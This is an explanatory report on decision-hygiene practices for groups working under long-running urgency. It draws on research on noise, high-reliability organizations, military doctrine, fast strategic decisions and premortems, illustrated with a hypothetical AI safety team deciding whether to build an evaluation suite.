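# Decision-hygiene practices for keeping judgment sound under sustained urgency

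## What sustained urgency asks of decision-making

Decision hygiene is a set of routine procedures for preventing errors of judgment without knowing in advance which errors would occur. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the idea in *Noise* (2021). Many of the procedures are older and come from soldiers, airline crews and forecasters who had little contact with one another. Before a decision, a team might imagine that its plan has already failed and ask why. Months later, it might compare what happened with what it had expected.

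These procedures matter most under sustained urgency, which is pressure to act fast that lasts for months or years, too long to meet with a short burst of extra effort. Hurry can damage judgment, but it does not always. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answering clinical questions with a search system got 64.7% right under low time pressure and 41.0% under high time pressure. *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations* reports that a mild time limit made little difference to nurses' judgments. An organization that hurries for years also has time to make the same mistake repeatedly and to lose the habits that would have exposed it.

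### Short and long emergencies

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, a 2022 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Anna Salamon addresses people who have put parts of their lives on hold because they regard the danger from advanced AI as an emergency. She offers two principles for deciding how much of normal life to suspend.

How far people should draw down their resources in an emergency depends on how long it will last. They can get more done on one narrow task by skipping meals and sleep, running up credit card debt, or calling in favours from friends, which Salamon describes as borrowing from the future. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to work on a problem, but someone who has a year will probably get more done by sleeping as usual tonight. Other resources run down and recover at different rates, but in a long emergency life should look mostly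 normal.

Salamon's second principle concerns how well people know what to do. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what they need to do, and may sensibly take a job with long, mind-numbing hours. A person without an accurate picture of the solution can't tell which skill, friendship or incidental reading will turn out to help, so they should be slow to trade general capacities for progress on one narrow path. This holds even when the emergency is short. Salamon thought the period of highest AI risk might come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and she based her advice mainly on how little was known about making AI safe. Expecting powerful AI sooner than she did is therefore not enough reason to dismiss her second principle.

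Buck raised a serious objection in the comments under the essay, though he described himself as very unconfident. He suggested that a high rate of burnout might be the right one, because some people are worth hiring if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most expected good by trying 60 hours and leaving the field permanently if they can't keep it up, especially if many more people will want to do the work later. Salamon replied that she would agree if a single engineering project were all that could affect AI safety and if each person's contribution mattered for only a year or two, but she thought neither was true. She argued that a newcomer who keeps learning may be worth more in two years than now, which roughly offsets the growth of the field. She also thought the work needed people who notice when a project has stopped making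 sense, and she expected people averaging 35 hours to do this more.

She also said that in 2009 she had told herself she would only need to work hard for five years, perhaps ten, and could cut corners, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. In 2022 she still did not think her part was negligible. Later events support her a little, since a two-year sprint begun in July 2022 would have ended in mid-2024 with the problem unsolved.

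She did not reply to two objections. The commenter steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles does more good, at the margin, than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Ben Pace doubted that daily life builds much capacity, since people spend most of it being happy in the moment and gaining local status. If free time does not build capacity by default, a manager cannot preserve capacity just by leaving people alone, and somebody has to choose which capacities to protect.

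Rob Bensinger complained that the essay seemed to discourage overwork when many readers needed to hear that they were asking too little of themselves. Salamon answered that she was not looking for a balance point. She wrote that weighing costs against benefits suited short crises that people understood reasonably well. Elsewhere, she preferred to observe which actions and attitudes built people's long-term abilities, though she admitted that she lacked the right concepts to say this well. Shmi compared the situation to a marathon of unknown length, since nobody could estimate how much work AI safety required or whether the goal was achievable. Salamon thought that even with AI five years away, giving up hobbies and deep interests would usually not reduce the risk.

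Her evidence that people were being harmed is thin. When Howie Lempel asked how many people she knew who had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or interests, she recalled five who had told her so unprompted and about twenty more about whom she was partly guessing. The two principles do not depend on that count, though, and they also apply to organizations. An organization borrows from its future when it cancels a review, stops asking for second opinions or lets nobody read outside the current project, although doing so for one afternoon does little harm.

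### A running example

A hypothetical group of twelve AI safety researchers must decide whether to commit four people for six months to building an evaluation suite, a set of tests that measure what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The project would take 24 person-months, a third of the group's labour over that period. The members believe that new models are arriving faster than anyone can test them, and every week of discussion feels wasted to them.

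Six months is too long to work without enough sleep. The group also doesn't know whether its suite would make any model safer, so it has good reason to keep whatever would let it notice in the third month if it won't.

### Decision hygiene and the errors it prevents

The word "hygiene" comes from a comparison with handwashing. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that people who follow a sound procedure never learn which errors they avoided, just as people who wash their hands never learn which diseases they avoided. He called the work a little thankless. Such work is easy to drop under pressure because nothing visibly goes wrong on the day it stops.

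Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish bias, the average error in a set of judgments, from noise, the unwanted variation among them. If several people estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take and most guess too low, the average shortfall is bias and the spread of the guesses is noise. Noise can be far larger than managers expect. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman describes having many underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases. When asked how much two underwriters would differ, executives most often say 10%, but the variation was close to 50%.

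In the book, decision hygiene means procedures that reduce noise. This report also uses the term for procedures against bias and simple failures to notice. Kahneman gave some support for this wider use when he told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that reducing noise would almost certainly reduce bias too, because people who must examine a problem in separate parts have less chance to jump to a conclusion and then collect support for it.

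The most detailed procedure of this kind is the mediating assessments protocol, which Kahneman and Sibony developed with Lovallo in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The decision makers first list a handful of attributes on which the choice depends. For the evaluation suite, these might be whether AI developers would use it, whether its tests would measure what they claim to measure, whether four people can finish in six months, and how much the group would lose by taking them off other work. People then rate each attribute on the facts, without influencing one another. Where possible, they also take an outside view by comparing the case with similar past cases, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein advise in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*. At the decision meeting, the members discuss the ratings one at a time, and nobody argues for or against the whole project until all the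 ratings are on display, unless a fact emerges that settles the matter by itself. The members then use their overall judgment to decide, without a formula to weight the ratings. Delaying that judgment keeps an impressive demonstration of the tests from making everyone more optimistic about the schedule.

The protocol adds little work, according to Lovallo and his co-authors, and members of a venture capital firm that adopted it told them it saved time. Most of its scientific support comes from research on job interviews. Dozens of studies show that employers judge candidates more accurately in structured interviews, which score separate traits before any overall verdict, and the protocol treats a strategic option like a job candidate. Its designers expected that measuring the protocol's own effects would take years. Kahneman told Frueh that "a fair amount" of the wider programme "is speculative"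 and that researchers had not yet tested it. He saw a real risk that procedures would demoralize people and turn judgment into bureaucracy. He still had more confidence in institutions improving their thinking than in individuals doing so, which is a reason to put the effort into a group's routines.

### High-reliability organizations

Some organizations keep their judgment sound under pressure for years. High-reliability organizations run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying them in the 1980s, starting with aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe list five habits of such organizations, two of which are most relevant to a research group. One is preoccupation with failure. People report errors and near misses, and they treat a small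 lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, because success tends to breed overconfidence and silence opposing views. The other is deference to expertise. When trouble comes, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Roberts points out in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the hierarchy still decides as usual on an ordinary day.

Both habits appear in the original carrier study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987). The study found that the lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations at once without asking a superior. Officers might later criticize the sailor's judgment, but they did not punish a mistaken halt, and they often praised a correct one in public. During landings, as many as a dozen people around the ship might listen to the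 same exchange about the settings of the arresting gear (the cables that stop an aircraft on the deck) and react to anything unusual.

The same study gives a small example of a short-term saving that caused later problems. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the training period before deployment, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment and a lasting effect on morale. Rochlin and colleagues also described the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it was not ready until well after the situation had become dangerous. Many mission-driven research groups would recognize that description.

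The lessons from carriers are limited. Roberts concedes that researchers in the field do not agree on a definition of high reliability, and that most start by choosing organizations they already believe are reliable. Such studies cannot establish how many accident-prone organizations had the same habits. People on a flight deck also see the results of their decisions within seconds, whereas a badly chosen research project can seem to be going well for a year. A research group therefore has to create its own feedback by writing down predictions and setting fixed dates to check them.

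### The practices and their cost

The practices in the table address different errors at different moments. The times are rough planning estimates for the group of twelve, not measurements.

| Practice | What people do | Error it targets | When | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediating assessments protocol | Rate each aspect of a choice before judging the whole | A first impression that colours all later evidence | Before a large decision | A few hours beyond the usual analysis |
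| Premortem | Imagine that the plan has failed and write down why | Overconfidence, and doubts that members keep to themselves | Once a plan exists, before commitment | About an hour |
| Strategy red team | Assign people to challenge the plan and its assumptions | Assumptions that everyone inside the group shares | Before a commitment that is costly to reverse | Days to weeks for one or two people |
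| Kill criteria | Fix a result and a date that will end or change the project | Putting more into a failing project because of what has already gone in | At the start, with a check on each date | An hour or two to set |
| Decision journal | Record reasons, alternatives and forecasts with probabilities | Rewriting one's past reasons after the result is known | On the day of the decision | 15 to 30 minutes |
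| Speaking-up norms | Invite objections from juniors and act on them | Silence from the person who has seen the problem | At every meeting | Minutes each time, plus some training |
| Scheduled reviews and pauses | Stop to ask whether the work still makes sense | Drift away from the original purpose | On fixed dates, or after a warning sign | Half a day for a review; days or more for a pause |
| Protected exploration | Reserve hours for questions outside the current plan | Attention that narrows to the current project | Weekly or in blocks | A tenth to a fifth of working hours |
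| After-action review | Compare what people intended with what happened, and agree on changes | Repeating a mistake, or crediting skill for luck | After a milestone or an incident | 15 minutes to an hour |

Most of these practices take little time compared with the work that depends on the decision. At 160 working hours per person per month, the evaluation suite will take 3,840 hours. A one-hour premortem with all twelve members takes twelve, or about 0.3% of that. Exploration takes the most time, since a tenth of the four builders' time over six months is 2.4 person-months, and the group will notice the loss. Sibony himself accepted that reducing noise is sometimes not worth the effort, and a group that applied the whole table to every choice would have little time left for research.

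### Three grades of evidence

People who say that one of these practices works may mean different things. Suppose that before an exercise the twelve researchers can name five ways the suite might fail, and that afterwards they can name fifteen. This is evidence of *more concerns raised*. Such evidence is common because an experimenter can collect it in a single session. But the ten new concerns may be trivial, or the group may note them and carry on as before.

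Evidence of *better-placed confidence* is harder to get. The members might put the chance of finishing on time at 90% before the exercise and 60% after it. That drop alone doesn't show improvement, because an exercise can make people gloomier about good and bad plans alike. To show improvement, someone has to track many such forecasts and find that the events people call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Forecasters call this match calibration.

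An organization wants *better outcomes*, such as fewer accidents or projects that do what people built them to do. A small group makes a decision as large as the one about the evaluation suite perhaps once or twice a year, and luck affects every result, so the group can hardly detect an improvement from its own record. Detecting an improvement also requires a comparison. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, with about a million separate settings of the arresting gear, and Rochlin and colleagues found no recorded setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. But they could not compare this extraordinary record with that of a carrier that had the same crew and aircraft but lacked the constant cross-checking.

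## How much time to give a decision

Every practice in the table takes time from the work itself, and sometimes the work is the better use of that time. A rival may act first, the facts may change before anyone has finished analysing them, or more thought may not improve the choice. Fighter pilots, Marines and fire officers have all given reasons for deciding early, and a group that knows those reasons can tell when to skip a slower procedure.

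### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, thought that every decision-maker repeats the same four steps. They observe what is happening, orient themselves by making sense of it using what they already know, decide, and act. The action changes the situation, and they begin again. This cycle is usually called the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps.

In his briefing *Patterns of Conflict* (charts reproduced on the website Slightly East of New, 2010), Boyd argued that to win, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle. Tempo is the speed at which an organization decides and acts, relative to a rival or to events. If one side completes a cycle in an hour and the other needs three, the faster side has acted three times by the time the slower side acts on what it saw, and the slower side's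 move fits a situation that no longer exists. Boyd expected the slower side to lose an accurate picture of events and fall into confusion and disorder.

*Non-Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on the briefing, illustrates this with two Korean War fighter jets. The MiG-15 could climb, accelerate and turn better than the F-86, but Boyd thought these were the wrong measures because they cover only the last step of the loop and leave out how well a pilot can see the enemy and predict the next move.

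INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, calls the common reading of Boyd's OODA loop, that the shorter loop always wins, an over-simplification. Boyd never published most of his work, so the main source is a collection of lecture slides. According to a passage in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), what counts is relative tempo and variety of rhythm, and a force that always moves at top speed becomes predictable. Fighters in unconventional wars often slow down on purpose to wait for better conditions. Critics also reject the picture of a loop, pointing out that armies observe and orient themselves continuously but make decisions only now and then.

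A research group has to keep up with events. If AI developers replace their models every few months and the group takes a year to choose its tests, the tests will always fit models that nobody uses any more. But a large part of Boyd's argument is about confusing an enemy, and that part does not apply to a research group, which gains nothing if developers lose track of events.

### Deciding with incomplete information

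*Warfighting* (1997), the U.S. Marine Corps' short manual on how Marines should think about war, makes the best-known official case for deciding early. It argues that information in war is always incomplete and often wrong, so a commander who waits for certainty will never get it and will lose the initiative to the enemy. Commanders should therefore choose a promising course of action with acceptable risk, and do so faster than the enemy, even if a week's delay would produce a better plan. Junior commanders should act on their understanding of what their superior wants and report what they have done, without waiting for permission.

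The Marine Corps calls it a lack of moral courage to delay action in an emergency because information is incomplete. A research group should be wary of adopting that judgment, because people with doubts have good reason to keep quiet when their colleagues regard hesitation as cowardice.

The same manual sets limits that its admirers tend to leave out. Nobody can sustain high speed indefinitely, so operations alternate between fast and slow, which fits Salamon's advice about long emergencies. Commanders should not rush when they have time, as in deliberate planning. Intuition suits junior commanders in fluid situations, while senior commanders will more often compare several options analytically. Commanders should also try to arrange events so that several courses of action remain open at the decisive moment. A separate U.S. Marine Corps text on command and control calls for a way to make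 decisions in time and a way to change them quickly.

A popular version of the doctrine is the "70% solution", in which a decision that is 70% correct now is better than one that is 100% correct later. Sandboxx's *“Marine Corps Doctrinal Publication 1” offers great lessons* attributes this idea to the manual, but the manual's section on decision-making contains no such figure. A fixed threshold would not make much sense anyway, because 70% is plenty for choosing a file format but far too little for publishing something dangerous.

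### The one-third rule

Slow decisions at the top of an organization also use up other people's time. Armies therefore have a rule of thumb that leaders use no more than one third of the available time to plan and leave the rest to the people who must carry out the plan (Soldier Systems). The rule matters more when there are more levels of command. Suppose a brigade receives an order 27 hours before an attack. If the brigade staff takes 9 hours, the battalion staff 6 of the remaining 18, and the company commander 4 of the remaining 12, the platoons have 8 hours to prepare. If each level takes half of the time it receives, the platoons have less than three and a half hours.

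Headquarters often break the rule. Esli Pitts, a retired US Army colonel who coached units on exercises in Germany, blames inexperience. The staffs he observed had usually just formed and were going through the army's planning process for the first or second time. They worked so inefficiently that they "consistently denied subordinate echelons their two-thirds of the time", he writes in *Planning* (2025).

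Pitts also shows that the time spent on a plan is a poor guide to its quality. One airborne battalion wrote its order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance, but the ground plan was just a route from the drop zones and a circle around the airfield. After the exercise went badly, he gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used. They produced a much better one in 15 minutes, though by then they knew what had gone wrong. Too little planning can be just as damaging. A British battle group attacked on little more than its commander's statement of intent, and the enemy defeated its two tank companies one after the other because nobody had coordinated them.

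Units that plan fast have usually prepared for it. Perez (2025) points out in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* that army courses give students four to eight hours to plan, but a real change of orders may leave only one or two. Units have to make up the difference with practice and standard procedures.

The rule does not suit long projects. Brigadier General Ross Coffman writes in *The Major's Guide to Hurting Soldiers* (2018) that it is meant for planning at short notice. A third of the evaluation suite's six months would be two months of planning, which is far too long. But the rule works well if a developer offers the group access to a new model three weeks from now. The group's leaders should decide what to test within a week and leave the four builders two weeks to prepare the tests.

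### When a first impression is good enough

Some people decide well with hardly any deliberation. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list options and compare them. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed they would narrow the choice to two.

Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognizes the fire as similar to others, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work here. If it would, he does it. If he sees a problem, he modifies the plan, and he moves on to the next most plausible action only if he can't fix the problem. The method is fast because his experience lets him find a plausible action with little searching, but it still includes a check.

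Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating that intuition goes wrong, so he and Klein expected to disagree when they sat down to compare their views. They mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses.
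- The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through practice with good feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Political experts who make long-term forecasts meet neither, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Regular feedback can even mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

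People can't tell which kind of intuition they have by how it feels. Confidence depends a good deal on whether the evidence is consistent, so people become too sure when weak evidence all points the same way. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

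Skilled people also make fast decisions that end in disaster. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are usually expert in some parts of their job and not in others. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. The same is likely true of the twelve researchers. An engineer who has built many test suites can trust a strong feeling that this one will take longer than six months, if she kept track of how long the others took. But nobody in the group has had the practice to know by instinct whether a suite will change what AI developers do two years from now, so they have to deliberate about that part of the decision or admit that they are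 guessing.

### Evidence on speed and performance

If speed damaged decisions, companies that decide fast should do worse. The best-known study found the opposite. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, examined eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing so fast that information was often out of date. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team and timed ten major decisions, from the first deliberate step to the commitment. She classed four firms as fast and four as slow, and gives average times of 2.8 months and 14 months. (The ten durations in her table average 2.4 and 12 months, which is the same fivefold gap.)

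The fast teams did not get there by thinking less. Eisenhardt found that they differed from the slow ones in several ways:

- They followed current figures closely, such as bookings, cash and engineering milestones, and held 2.5 regular operations meetings a week on average. One slow firm spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.
- They considered several options at once and analysed each quickly, while most of the slow teams worked through one option at a time.
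- Their chief executives asked everyone for advice but relied most on one or two experienced colleagues.
- Everyone had a voice, though executives mainly wanted to make the choices in their own areas.
- They worked out budgets and schedules while making the decision and did not leave them for later.

Having several options saved time when the first choice failed. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap lost its preferred partner for an alliance, and its president quickly made a deal with the second choice. Another, Presidential, explored one product for nine months, and when that plan collapsed, it needed five more months to find a replacement. Eisenhardt also thought that people with several options feel less attached to any one of them, so they can drop it more easily after bad news.

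Klein's fire commanders, by contrast, did well considering one option at a time. They had seen many fires and could recognize familiar situations. A company that chooses a new strategy once every few years doesn't have that many past cases to draw on. A research group that chooses a project this large once or twice a year is more like the company, and should probably compare two or three projects at once.

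Part of the speed may come from how Eisenhardt measured it. She started timing when a team first took up the decision, but the fast teams had already done much of their thinking by then, through their daily attention to figures.

The fast firms also performed better afterwards. Sales rose at all four, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another lost 30% of its sales. A third slow firm recovered after it appointed a new chief executive who decided faster. Eisenhardt called this evidence "tenuous", because many things affect a firm's performance, and she warned that snap decisions by an impulsive leader might turn out very differently. Good management could also explain both the speed and the sales. But two of the fast firms were struggling at the time of the study, so a firm did not have to be doing well already to decide quickly.

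Larger studies give some support for deciding quickly. Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster decisions predicted later growth and profit. The four-year span makes it less likely that success led to speed, but the executives themselves reported both. According to Shepherd (2020), Judge and Miller also found a positive link in fast-changing environments in 1991. Shepherd still considers the question open, noting that there are few studies, their results conflict, and nobody has settled whether speed helps or harms the quality of a decision. Higher profit doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because a mediocre decision can still be profitable if a firm makes it before its competitors do.

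Experience may account for part of the link as well. *Managerial Determinants of Decision Speed in New Ventures* (2005) surveyed 98 internet start-ups and found that firms decided faster when their founders were older or had started a company before. If experienced people decide both faster and better, telling inexperienced people to hurry will not help them. A study from the Mendoza School of Business found that analysts wanted a new chief executive to act fast when the company was healthy and the executive came from inside it. In a troubled company, they saw risk in moving too fast and in moving too slowly. These findings are about what analysts prefer, and the analysts may be wrong.

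None of these studies randomly assigned teams to decide quickly or slowly, so none shows that a given team would do better by speeding up. But they suggest that a slow decision isn't necessarily careful. An executive on one of the slow teams that Eisenhardt studied said, "You don't know any more even though you wait." These teams often spent their extra months on a single option, or on deciding whether to change strategy before anyone had proposed a new one.

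### Sorting decisions by reversibility and delay

A group can decide how long to deliberate by considering how hard the decision would be to undo and how much the group would lose by waiting.

| | Waiting costs little | Waiting costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Let the person closest to the work decide. *Example: which software to write the tests in.* | Decide now and set a date to look again. *Example: a two-week trial of a new model that starts on Monday.* |
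| **Hard to undo** | Take the time, and use the slower procedures. *Example: publishing tests that explain how to draw out a dangerous ability.* | Do the reversible part now and keep the rest open. If that is impossible, estimate whether more time is worth its cost. *Example: an exclusive contract with a developer who wants an answer this week.* |

Most decisions in a research group are easy to undo, and the group should make them quickly. Decisions that are both urgent and hard to undo cause the most trouble. Often the best response is to make the decision smaller. The group might accept a one-month contract or ask for another week. Asking has no downside and shows whether the deadline is real.

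People often misjudge how reversible a decision is. A group can reverse a decision only if it is still willing to. The group could in theory abandon the evaluation suite at any time, but by the third month someone will have promised it to a funder and the builders will want to finish.

### Estimating whether more time is worth its cost

For a decision that is hard to undo and costly to delay, a rough calculation can help. The group should deliberate further while

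Δp × G > C + h × V

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of choosing the better option, and G is how much more the better option is worth than the worse one. C is the work lost during the delay, h is the chance that the opportunity lapses in that time, and V is the value of the opportunity. The left side is what the group expects to gain by thinking longer, and the right side is what it expects to lose.

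Suppose the twelve researchers believe they have a 60% chance of making the right choice about the suite today, and that two more weeks would raise it to 70%. They value both the right choice and the opportunity at 24 person-months, the labour the project would take. They also see a 5% chance that the opportunity will lapse in that time, perhaps because another group starts the same work. The expected gain from waiting is 0.10 × 24, or 2.4 person-months, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 24, or 1.2.

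If all four builders stop and wait during half a month of deliberation, the group loses two person-months of work. It loses only half a person-month if one of them deliberates while the other three carry on with useful work.

| Two more weeks of deliberation | Gain (Δp × G) | Work lost (C) | Risk of lapse (h × V) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four people wait | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Decide now |
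| One deliberates, three work | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Deliberate |
| One deliberates, three work at half their usual rate | 2.4 | 1.25 | 1.2 | Decide now, by a hair |
| One deliberates, three work, but the group could stop a bad project after six weeks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Decide now |

The last row shows why reversibility matters. If the group would really notice a mistake and stop after six weeks, a wrong start would waste 6 person-months instead of 24, so the group would gain much less from getting the choice right at the outset.

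### Where the estimates mislead

All these numbers are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the result. With one person deliberating, the extra two weeks must raise the chance of a good choice by just over 7 percentage points to be worthwhile, and nobody can tell 7 points from 10 by introspection. The calculation is more useful for showing which guess matters most than for making the decision.

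The most likely mistake is to overestimate Δp. Two weeks of discussion usually makes people feel surer, even if they have learned nothing. Before agreeing to wait, the group should name a fact it could learn in that time and say how it would change the decision. For instance, the group could ask five developers whether they would use the suite, and drop the project if none would. If no answer would change anyone's mind, Δp is zero and the group should decide today.

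Under sustained urgency, people are also likely to overestimate h. A feeling that everything is moving fast is no evidence that this opportunity will disappear within a fortnight. The group can check by counting how many of its last ten opportunities lapsed that quickly. It can also underestimate h by treating each short delay as harmless. A 5% risk every two weeks adds up to almost an even chance of losing the opportunity within six months.

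Person-months measure effort, which may have little to do with what the suite is worth. The suite could be worth far more than 24 person-months if it stopped the release of a dangerous model, or nothing if nobody used it. When G and V are equal, the rule reduces to (Δp − h) × G > C. In the example Δp is larger than h, so higher stakes favour waiting, which people under pressure may not expect. If G were above 40 person-months, it would be worthwhile for all four people to stop and think. The importance of a decision is a good reason not to delay it only when the opportunity is disappearing faster than the group is learning.

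Setting V at the full 24 also overstates the loss from delay somewhat, because the group loses nothing if a bad project lapses. The calculation assumes that people learn only by deliberating, but a week spent building a crude version of one test might teach them more than a week of meetings. The person deliberating could well spend part of the fortnight building one.

When the two weeks are over, the group should estimate again before extending the delay, because the easiest facts to find usually come first. If another two weeks would raise the chance of a good choice only from 70% to 73%, one person's deliberation would gain 0.72 person-months and lose 1.7, so the group should decide with what it knows.

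## Running a premortem

A premortem is one of the least demanding ways for a group to give a choice more thought. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The method comes from Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) blames many failures on people keeping their doubts about a plan to themselves.

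People stay quiet about their doubts to keep the peace or because they feel social pressure. Klein demonstrated this at a 2022 class attended by Patty McDermott, who works at the American research organization MITRE. He gave people time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up. In a premortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed, so a person who finds a flaw is doing what the leader asked.

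### The procedure

Klein described an hour-long version in a 2003 book, and the US National Weather Service (NWS) condensed it into a handout, *The Pre-Mortem*. The steps below follow the handout, with some details from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear site. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), reviews 39 premortems held there.

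1. **Brief the plan.** The project lead describes it, including the first months after the work is finished. A test suite that nobody uses has failed even if the builders deliver it on time.
2. **Declare that it has failed.** The facilitator claims to look into a crystal ball and see a complete, embarrassing disaster. The ball is too cheap to show the cause.
3. **Write in silence.** Everyone lists reasons for the failure, alone. Klein allows three minutes. Teams at Savannah River take up to 20, and move on when fewer than a fifth of the people are still writing.
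4. **Read in turn.** Each person reads one reason, and the facilitator writes it where everyone can see it. They keep going round until all the lists are empty, so no one person uses up everybody else's points.
5. **Rank.** Each member puts three sticky notes on the three reasons that worry them most.
6. **Change the plan.** The team deals with the worst two or three problems at once and sets another meeting for the rest.
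7. **Give each change an owner and a date.** Klein leaves the follow-up to the project manager, but a named person and a deadline make it harder to forget. He also has the team reread the list every three or four months. In a six-month project that means only one rereading, so once a month would be better.

In one of Klein's own cases, a team was starting work on software to help the military plan air campaigns. One member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut and the project succeeded. Klein chose this story to promote his method, so it doesn't show how often a premortem finds something so useful.

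### Timing, leadership and length

Advisers disagree about when to hold the meeting. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* places it just before the final commitment. Koller and Lovallo hold it after the decision to proceed, so that people discuss how to reduce the risks and nobody seems to be attacking the project. Teams at Savannah River prefer to hold it early, because people feel less guilty about naming problems before their colleagues have put much work into the plan.

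A small research group should usually hold a premortem once it has a written plan but before it has promised anything to a funder. A premortem held after the decision can improve a bad project but is unlikely to stop it. If the team finds an obstacle it can't get past, Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, advises starting the plan over, which is much easier before anyone has begun the work.

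Koller and Lovallo say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. It is less clear who should read first. Klein starts with the project manager, but many groups prefer their leader to speak last so that juniors don't just agree. The silent writing removes much of this problem because everyone has a list before anyone speaks. A group can also combine the two approaches by having the project lead read first and the director of the organization read last. The lead names a real weakness in their own plan, which shows that criticism is welcome.

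There is little evidence on whether people should run a premortem alone or together. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 43 students evaluate a plan either alone or with group discussion, and found no significant difference in how much their confidence changed. With so few students, they could easily have missed a difference. Older brainstorming research, which they cite, found that groups produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working separately. This supports Klein's order, in which people first write alone and then look for solutions together. A team can also invite what EFCOG calls a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

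McDermott says that a premortem can take less than half an hour, with two minutes for writing down reasons and two more for writing down what each person could do about them. Ruettimann, in *How to Run a Premortem*, also sets a two-minute timer, in a version that one person can do alone. A small team could fit the essentials into ten minutes:

- one minute to state the plan and declare it a failure
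- two minutes to write in silence
- four minutes to read out one reason each
- two minutes to write down remedies
- one minute to choose a change, an owner and a date

This would suit the two-week trial of a new model that starts on Monday. It would be too short for the evaluation suite, because twelve people would have only 20 seconds each to speak.

Even a few minutes of joint planning can help. *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions to clarify roles* describes a randomized trial in which trainee doctors faced simulated emergencies. Some teams first had four minutes to discuss what to expect and how to organize themselves. Those teams' clinical scores were about 11% higher, although the plausible range ran from almost no gain to twice that. The doctors did not imagine a failure, so the trial supports short planning talks in general rather than premortems specifically.

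### What the 30% figure means

The number most often quoted in favour of premortems is misleading. Klein's article says that prospective hindsight (imagining that an event has already happened) improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in that research who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

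So a person who would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be wrong. This is evidence that people raised more concerns, but it does not show that they predicted the future 30% better.

The stronger claim has spread anyway. Armbruster, Moran and Shirley (2014) quote it to public health workers in *Pre-Mortem Analysis*, and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it for people who build machine-learning systems. EFCOG changes it to an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

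### Experiments on plans and teams

In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects people's confidence in a plan. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

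Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show which students had the right amount of confidence. The rise at the end is also somewhat suspect, because writing down a remedy may reassure people whether or not it would work.

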